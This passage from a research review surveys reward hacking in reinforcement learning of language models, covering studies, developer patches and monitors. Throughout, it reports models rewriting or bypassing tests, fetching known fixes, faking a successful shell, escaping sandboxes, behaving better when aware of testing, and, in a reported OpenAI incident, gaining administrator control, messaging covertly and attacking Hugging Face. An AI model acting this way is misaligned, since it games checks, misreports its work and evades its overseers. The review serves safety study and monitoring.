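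From these results, Prime Intellect argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on how designers specify the reward. On this account, a policy learns to hack only if the hidden reward varies between attempts, the policy has some chance of producing the exploit at the start, and the visible task does not dominate what it learns. The visible task dominates while the policy is still improving at it. Once the policy has mastered the task, or the task is too hard for it, the hidden reward is the main thing left to learn.

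The finding about easy tasks applies only to some exploits. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the bonus came on top of the visible reward, so a model that followed every rule could still gain by adding "silver". Flattering an AI judge can work the same way. An exploit of a test suite usually replaces honest work, so a model that has mastered the task no longer gains from it. Tasks that are too hard are a problem with both kinds of exploit. In all the difficulty settings that Prime Intellect lists, half the texts contained "silver" within 100 steps. The training dynamics affected how soon the model learned the exploit, which existed because of the reward.

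In one experiment that resembles a patch backfiring, Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter v, so any text containing "silver" would lose some visible reward. The model used the word more often. Because so many English words contain a v, the rule limited how far the visible score could rise, which left the bonus for "silver" as the easiest way to improve. A designer who adds a check against an exploit should therefore also test how much harder the check makes honest work.

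Instructions could also backfire. When the prompt told the model not to write about metals, "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 instead of step 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made the model more likely to produce the word, which may be a weakness of very small models.

### Why some exploits appear hundreds of steps later

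Exploits that earn the same reward can appear at very different points in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge one known bias at a time, so that an answer earned an extra 0.5 if it had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the four biases on two sets of tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of answer.

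One explanation for why some exploits emerge sooner than others is how often the exploited feature occurs in good answers. In the first 60 steps on instruction-following tasks, answers with the favored words were slightly more likely than others to be good. Training reinforced the words along with the good answers, and the exploit emerged at step 116. Answers that praised themselves had only about half the odds of being good, and that exploit did not emerge until step 478. The explanation rests on six cases, but it suggests that the first exploits designers see will tend to be those that accompany good answers.

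Difficulty also affected how fast an exploit spread after the policy discovered it. The format exploit spread more slowly than the others and was harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

These delays could mislead a designer who patches exploits one at a time. On the instruction-following tasks, the word, format and self-praise exploits appeared at steps 116, 301 and 478 in separate runs. If a single judge had all three biases and the timings stayed the same, a designer who fixed the first at step 116 would see no hacking for almost 200 steps.

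Chance and training settings also affect when hacking becomes common. Deng and colleagues measured the first step at which at least half the attempts were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach that point. The learning rate and the order of the problems also changed the timing, and moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. Even with identical settings, using five runs to predict the median timing in five others gave an average error of 24%. Small gaps in Prime Intellect's results, such as 47 steps against 51, could therefore be noise.

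Deng and colleagues built a simulator that used ten runs of a smaller model to make better predictions, with an error of 11%. They used it to find an order for the same problems that let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking dominated. The loophole stayed open, so reordering the problems only delays the exploit. That may be enough for a developer who plans to stop training before hacking dominates. But a developer testing a patch has reason to repeat the training several times, because runs vary and the exploit could simply take longer to appear in a run that looks clean.

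### Exploits that a model can use but doesn't

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Hints in the problem descriptions made each exploit possible to work out. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, measured hacking grew a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of the increase in hacking came from honest but faulty solutions that passed weak tests.

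The researchers fine-tuned several models to imitate 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on the 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits but differed in how readily they did so unprompted.

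Anthropic also reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to discover exploits without being told about them, according to Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. When MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company trained models to hack its production coding environments in a 2025 study, they first told the models about the exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to the training text.

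*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced part of this work with openly available models and three known exploits. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers had to choose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and to change the training settings to encourage exploration.

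Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding environments without telling them about any exploits, and both models found their first ones fairly easily. GPT-OSS 120B had failed to learn hacking from the synthetic documents in the British experiment. The same model can therefore find exploits in one set of environments and miss them in another, so a clean record in one set is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

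### Whether one exploit teaches a policy to look for others

If exploiting one flaw makes a policy better at finding others, the policy will be more dangerous each time a flaw is patched. There is good evidence that experience makes policies more prone to exploit flaws and quicker to return to old exploits, but much weaker evidence that it makes them better at discovering new ones.

*Countdown-Code* trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles whose tests they could rewrite, and only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) cheated. That was enough to make most of the larger models start hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up hacking 96% of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning,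 that model's hacking stayed near zero.

The examples also seem to have taught a specific method. The fine-tuned model cheated almost entirely by overriding the test, while one of the two models that had discovered cheating on their own changed the target number to match a sum it could do. But on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the fine-tuned model cheated by writing the answers to visible tests directly into its programs. Such programs made up 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any training on the puzzles. *Countdown-Code* concludes that models generalize a disposition to exploit rewards and not just a technique. That may be true, but hardcoding test answers is a well-known trick, so the model did not need to get better at finding exploits to use it.

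*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports a similar shift between very different exploits. Training a policy only to flatter users raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* measured how fast an old exploit comes back. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on flawed coding tests took 164 steps to reach a sustained hacking rate of 25%. With the rate at 40%, the researchers switched to an accurate reward, and hacking fell to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and the hacking rate returned to 25% in only 22 steps. Throughout the 80 steps with the accurate reward, the model could still explain how a bad solution would get past the flawed tests.

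The quick return suggests that exploits can come back fast if later changes undo a patch. It doesn't show that the model had become better at searching for exploits, because it was still using these old ones on 3% of attempts. Another branch of the experiment came closer to testing this. The researchers blocked all three known types of exploit and kept training, and the model's ability to reason about exploits hardly declined. The study doesn't report whether the model found a fourth type.

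The most direct evidence comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, who tested their trained models in unfamiliar environments. The models tried to hack more often than before training and succeeded more often. In one environment, the expected exploit was to get access to more processors than the task allowed. The model usually computed the results in advance instead and reused them while the timer ran.

In other environments, the model tried the first exploit it thought of and stopped. In a maze task, it could have found the reward function by looking through the files, but it rarely did. When it did, it exploited the function successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training gave the models a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, but not much persistence in looking for new ones. They caution that longer training might change this, and that a small length penalty may have discouraged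 exploration.

Similarly, fine-tuning mostly made EleutherAI's models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, though a few exploits appeared only after fine-tuning.

A model that already knows many ways to hack can still get around a patch. Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests in one environment so that no single trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS then learned to bypass the tests altogether by replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. A developer can reduce this advantage by restarting from a version of the model saved before it learned to hack, and by removing successful exploits from any data used to train the next model.

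### Whether stronger models exploit more

A more capable model is better at finding exploits but needs them less often. Suppose a model uses an exploit whenever its honest attempt fails and it can find one. The table shows how often three hypothetical models would then exploit a task, first when all three get the same tasks, and then when each gets tasks chosen so that it solves half of them honestly.

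| Model | Solves the same tasks honestly | Finds an exploit when it fails | Exploits on the same tasks | Exploits when half the tasks are too hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Middling | 60% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% | 45% |

On a fixed set of tasks, hacking rises and then falls as models improve. If the tasks get harder along with the models, hacking keeps rising. Training is closer to the second case, because developers often replace tasks that a policy has mostly learned to solve.

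Hacking increased with model size in one study and decreased in another. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the final hacking rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the best conditions tested. The tasks differ too much to tell whether both results fit a single relationship between model size and hacking.

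Training history can matter more than ability. In Thaman's tool-use benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of standard tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but Claude used no exploits and o3 used them in 11.8% of runs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, yet their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. Developers trained R1-Zero directly from that base with reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differs in other ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of a link between reinforcement learning and exploits, but not as proof that one caused the other.

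Longer chains of tasks raised exploit rates much as the benchmark's harder variants did, with a sharp rise at five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check itself, so honest work becomes less certain to succeed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that stronger models hack less. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, but never zero. It also grew with the size of the program, and the cutoff for the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code.

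But this gap includes honest failures. Most of it came from features that worked separately but failed in combination, and deliberate exploits were rare. The result therefore shows mainly that stronger models write better programs. Adding tests of combined features, a natural patch, cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9 but raised the gap for a C compiler by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet the extra demands honestly.

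One of the rare exploits shows how selection can favor cheating even after an agent has made real progress. The agent had written a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure around the agent kept it because its visible score was higher.

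*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer at the time, cheated on 76% of one set of software repair tasks, but on only 2.9% of a set of simpler coding problems. Among Claude models, however, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. When honest work cannot succeed, whether a model passes depends on its ability to cheat and its tendency to do so, and training can reduce that tendency even as the ability grows.

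Some models cheated less when they could stop and flag a faulty task for a human. On another set of repair tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

The models also differed in how many ways they cheated, which affected how well a patch worked. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for particular tests, redefined what it means for two values to be equal, and made functions return different answers on repeated calls. Making the test files read-only was especially effective against Opus 4.1 because it blocked that model's main method, but any model that could use the other methods could still cheat.

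## What AI developers report from patching during training

Developers of large models have to discover during training which exploits remain after a patch, whereas the *ImpossibleBench* researchers could list the ways of cheating that remained after they made the test files read-only. Several developers have described an exploit, the patch they made and what the policy did next. Their accounts are less controlled than the experiments in which researchers patch a reward source and attack it again, because developers rarely train a second copy of a large model without the patch.

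### Agents that fetch the published fix

One of the fullest accounts is the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained a software engineering agent on real bugs from GitHub, a code-hosting website. Programmers had already fixed these bugs, so the version history supplied with a task could contain the fix, and an agent could find it with one command. The team deleted the later changes from the histories and removed the stored links to the original projects.

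Many new exploits appeared later in training. Agents restored the link to GitHub, downloaded the project again, or fetched its history with general download tools. The team considered it unreasonable to cut network access completely, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. Its second patch blocked any command that contained both a repository address and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent which action was prohibited. After reading attempts by hand, the team concluded that this rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

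The first patch fits the argument from the nearest unblocked strategy well, since the new exploits reached the same answer by a slightly longer route. The evidence that the second patch held is weaker, because the team gives no exploit rate and doesn't say how many attempts it read. It could have missed exploits that had become rare. The rule is also a surface patch, because it only looks for certain text in a command, and the answer is still on the internet. Agents can still install packages, and a newer release may contain the fix, as Xiaomi's agents discovered.

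When the team trained without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve answers through various commands as it became more capable. With the blocker, its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team attributes to a new ability to work on long tasks. The comparison shows that the blocker changed what the policy learned, but it doesn't establish that the first patch caused the new exploits, because the policy had also improved after that patch. A third run with the original histories left in place would help separate the two explanations.

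Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, had the same problem with its model GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden tests, and it tried such exploits more often than its predecessor. Zhipu's patch first applies rules to flag suspicious actions, then uses a language model to judge them. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that the system returns dummy data when it blocks a command, so that training can continue.

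The two patches give the agent different information. Qwen's agent finds out immediately that a command is forbidden and can try another in the same attempt. GLM-5.2 receives dummy data, so it may not detect that its exploit has failed and has less reason to switch. But dummy data would also mislead an agent that the filter blocked by mistake. Without exploit rates from both companies, it isn't clear which design works better.

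Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi all found the same flaw, which gives some support to the argument that exploits are finite. A developer can learn from the others' reports and protect thousands of tasks with one change to how it prepares them. But a public answer can reach an agent by many routes, and the Qwen team needed two rounds of patches for this flaw alone.

### A monitor that the team keeps updating

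A later paper from the Qwen team, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a policy improves. In one experiment, the team examined attempts by a model called Qwen-Turbo in environments it had already hardened by cleaning the project histories and cutting network access for tasks that did not need it. The model passed the tests on 60% of all attempts. The pass rate was 57% when it searched the project's history, 41% when it tampered with the grading program, and 72% when it retrieved a ready-made solution, which it did in 4.3% of attempts.

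The team infers that hardening reduced the reward advantage of the known leaks, while actively searching for solutions still earned rewards. The first inference is less certain than the second, because an agent may tamper with the grader mainly on tasks where it is stuck. If honest attempts at those tasks pass 10% of the time and tampering passes 41% of the time, tampering roughly quadruples the agent's chance of a reward, even though 41% is below the overall average. To measure the advantage of tampering, the team would have to compare honest and dishonest attempts at the same tasks.

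Its next patch was a monitor that checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix. Training penalizes behavior that matches. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines a sample of new attempts for exploits that the list doesn't cover, and the team adds those that recur. The policy therefore acts as a continuing attacker, and the reviewer has to recognize the exploits that the policy finds.

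The table compares the results of policies trained with and without the monitor, averaged over three software repair benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |
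| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored policy's flagged successes fell by 28 points, and its unflagged successes rose by 20. If the gain came from legitimate solutions, this is a large improvement, and the lower total is the score without the exploits. But the monitor that supplied the penalties also counted the exploits, so some of the 20 points could come from exploits that neither the monitor nor the reviewer recognized.

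A study of other models makes the honest explanation more plausible. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested models on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When the researchers removed the version history and restricted the network to approved package sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but closing the main routes to them lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, unless it found another way to cheat. Qwen's monitored policy regained a similar share of its lost successes, 20 points out of 28.

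Agents therefore often use an exploit on tasks they can do honestly, perhaps because it is quicker or more reliable. On such tasks, agents can switch to honest work soon after a patch. The Qwen team could check its result in the same way by running both its policies without network access.

### Whether the reward has to keep changing

In the run without a monitor, the rate of unflagged successes dropped sharply late in training while the policy continued to pass many tests. This shows that one fixed reward source became unreliable, but not that every fixed reward would. It also doesn't show that the monitor had to keep changing, because the published comparison is between an updated monitor and none. A monitor with the original list might have worked nearly as well or failed halfway through, and it would take a third run with a frozen list to find out.

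*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to two theorems. One is the result on unhackable rewards discussed earlier, which allows safe proxies when the set of policies is finite. The other is Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behavior, such as always returning the right answer. But a grader doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any program it cannot verify, though it will then reject some correct ones. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect grader for unrestricted programs, but not a grader that is safe to optimize.

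Another experiment by the team is more favorable to patching. AI judges scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, and policies trained on those scores wrote longer and longer code to raise them. The team replaced these judges with one that also operates the page in a real browser, by clicking buttons or filling in forms, and scores what happens. Under the new judge, code length stayed stable and the policy did better on test tasks. This change stopped the known exploit for the length of that run, but the team did not report searching for exploits specific to the new judge, such as pages that work only for the actions it usually tries.

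The team also revised another AI judge's instructions several times, but did not train a policy against it. This judge inspects whole programs, and the team measured how often it picked the candidate, out of up to four, that did best on the original project's tests. With the first version of the instructions, the judge was right 57.9% of the time. In later versions, the team told it to test the whole program, forbade it to repair the code it was judging, and limited how much code it read, and the score reached 67.4%. With a further version that had more detailed rules, it scored only 59.6%. The team concludes that too many rules can overwhelm a judge, but the decline could be partly chance, because another measure of how well the judge ranked the programs hardly changed and a related model's accuracy varied by about 10 points between repeated runs.

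Another approach is to remove faulty tasks instead of patching exploits. One team used an AI reviewer to find tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests did not match the instructions. These faults were much more common among tasks that the policy never solved. Exploits get the most reinforcement where honest attempts fail, so discarding faulty tasks should weaken the incentive to cheat without closing any loophole. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks, but the team did not measure whether it reduced hacking.

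### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor continues to train its coding model, Composer, while customers use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In one of the two exploits it describes, Composer learned to write broken tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system originally discarded those examples instead of giving them a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as bad examples.

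In the second exploit, Composer learned to postpone risky edits by asking the user for clarification, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the behavior.

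An invented example shows how the exploits are related. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1, and Composer fails 80% of the time on some type of task. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken command earns 0 because the system discards it. The first patch lowers the reward for a broken command to −1, so an honest attempt beats it. But a clarifying question still earns 0, which beats an honest attempt by 0.6. Jackson and colleagues do not present the second exploit as a response to the first patch, and it may have arisen separately. Both exploits, however, rely on the same flaw: Composer could avoid a bad score by not doing the work.

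Jackson and colleagues argue that users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for broken commands and endless questions, which annoy people immediately, but less convincing for hidden security flaws. In comparison tests with users, an updated Composer's edits stayed in their code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the training reward may have been based on similar measures.

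New tasks later brought new exploits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company trained the next version on 25 times as many artificial tasks and made them harder as the model improved. In one kind of task, Cursor removes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it. The model once worked out the format of a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. In another case, it reconstructed a missing programming interface from compiled files. Cursor found both exploits with AI monitors and describes the workarounds as increasingly sophisticated.

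The finished model, Composer 2.5, still looked up answers when it could. In Jain's tests, its score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0% once the researchers closed the main leaks, the largest drop of any model in the study. Cursor had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this result, since the model is its own. The two exploits from the model's training were unrelated to these leaks, so the result doesn't show that Cursor's earlier patches had failed.

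### MIRI's case for escalation

In a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero concludes that AI agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating. MIRI believes that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction and campaigns for an international halt to its development. The review is a useful guide to what developers have published, but its choice of examples tends to support MIRI's position.

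Rogero's clearest example comes from a conference talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton about an incident at OpenAI. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI then revoked the models' access, patched the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterward they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

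This is displacement in a real training run, with far more serious consequences than a copied bug fix. As in the failed benchmark patches, where the agent could still access the grader's environment, OpenAI closed particular flaws but its models could still reach the system that contained those flaws. The story is weaker evidence about rewards because it does not show how much the messages raised the models' scores.

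The rest of Rogero's case for escalation is less direct. Rogero describes agents that look for leaked answers, then search GitHub, then find workarounds when developers restrict GitHub, and finally turn to other websites or cyberattacks. These examples come from different companies' models on different tasks, so they show that agents can use each route, but not that any one agent moved through the whole series as developers closed the earlier routes. Rogero also cites the Qwen agents' attempts to get around the first restrictions as escalation, but doesn't mention there that the team reported success with its second patch.

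Developers can also stop training while they make repairs. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models. The pause suggests the company did not trust patches made during training to fix the problems fast enough, at least in its highest-risk training.

### Lower exploit rates in newer models

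Developers also report progress. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on tasks that no honest attempt could pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a product announcement from September 2026, describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test measures how often a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible.

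| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
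| Going beyond the authorized target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

OpenAI's test is closest to a retest, because it recreates a failure the company already knew about. The older model also ran without the safeguards its released version has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes another test of a known opportunity, in which the model has to decline to use a planted exploit while working on difficult problems. Anthropic's impossible tasks are somewhat broader, because a model can cheat in any way that works, but they are still a fixed set, not a new search for flaws in the training environments. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit as few as 40 attempts per condition. With 40 attempts, the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% would be a difference of three attempts.

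Results from normal use and outside testing are mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found certain kinds of problem behavior in fewer than 0.01% of completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task. But an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to stay in, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A rate of 0.01% is reassuring for a single user, but at that rate a training batch the size of Xiaomi's would contain two or three attempts, enough for training to reinforce the behavior if it earned a reward.

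A model's low cheating rate can depend on the test. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran the latest Claude model, Fable 5.2, on a benchmark of environments with tempting shortcuts. It cheated close to 0% of the time in almost all of them and about 10% on average, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, and some of its solutions used different numbers from those it claimed to have used. In one environment where it did cheat, adding one line saying that the environment measured agents' behavior reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57% to 53%. Peralice collected these results in a couple of days and calls them very tentative.

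If a model cheats less when it believes it is being tested, a retest that finds no cheating may not reflect what it does elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes the company for saying little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

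OpenAI's perfect score also shows only that the model stayed within its authorized target. A model can do that and still write for the grader. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* warned users of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about several forms of reward hacking and called the model very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's judgment, not a measurement.

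METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported hacking in both 2025 and 2026. In a 2025 test that Rogero cites, a model hacked in 80% of runs. It still hacked in 80% when asked not to cheat, in 70% when asked not to reward hack, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. These rates are consistent with as few as 20 runs per prompt, so the differences may mean little, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behavior. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. That June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on the group's standard software tasks more often than any other public model tested on that setup.

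Finished models still exploited unfamiliar environments at high rates. The models and tasks were different, however, so the similar percentages do not show that a year of patching achieved nothing. Results for a single model can also vary greatly between benchmarks. In Jain's tests, closing the leaks in SWE-bench Pro lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, so the model seems to have gained almost nothing from them. But the same model tried to hack most of METR's MirrorCode tasks. A developer who had used only SWE-bench Pro might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

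### Which patches get into print

Published accounts are a poor sample of the patches developers make. Developers are more likely to write about a patch that fails in a surprising way, because there is often nothing to describe when a patch works. Suppose that out of 100 patches, 80 hold and 20 lead to a new exploit. If developers write about half of the failures but only 5% of the successes, readers will see ten failures and four successes. It will seem that 71% of patches lead to a new exploit, when the true figure is 20%. A failure may also become public because it harms someone else, as OpenAI's did.

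Companies have the opposite incentive when they describe how a problem ended, because they want customers to trust the model they are about to release. They usually publish after making a repair that seems to work, and the accounts from Qwen and Cursor both end soon after such a repair. Any exploit that appears later would be described in the next model's report, if at all. The true rate of displacement could therefore be lower or higher than these accounts suggest.

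The model also changes between measurements. GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its general training, its alignment training and any environments that OpenAI repaired, so the fall from 48% to 0% does not isolate the effect of patching. Even within one run, a later exploit may result from a patch, a more capable policy or a harder set of tasks. A developer could separate these causes by saving a copy of the policy just before a patch, continuing training from it with and without the patch, and using the same attacker to search both resulting policies for exploits.

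Penalizing detected exploits can train a policy to avoid detection while continuing to exploit. Jain's method closes the exploit route and then measures how much of the score is left, so it doesn't rely on a monitor's count. It works only for routes the developer already knows about.
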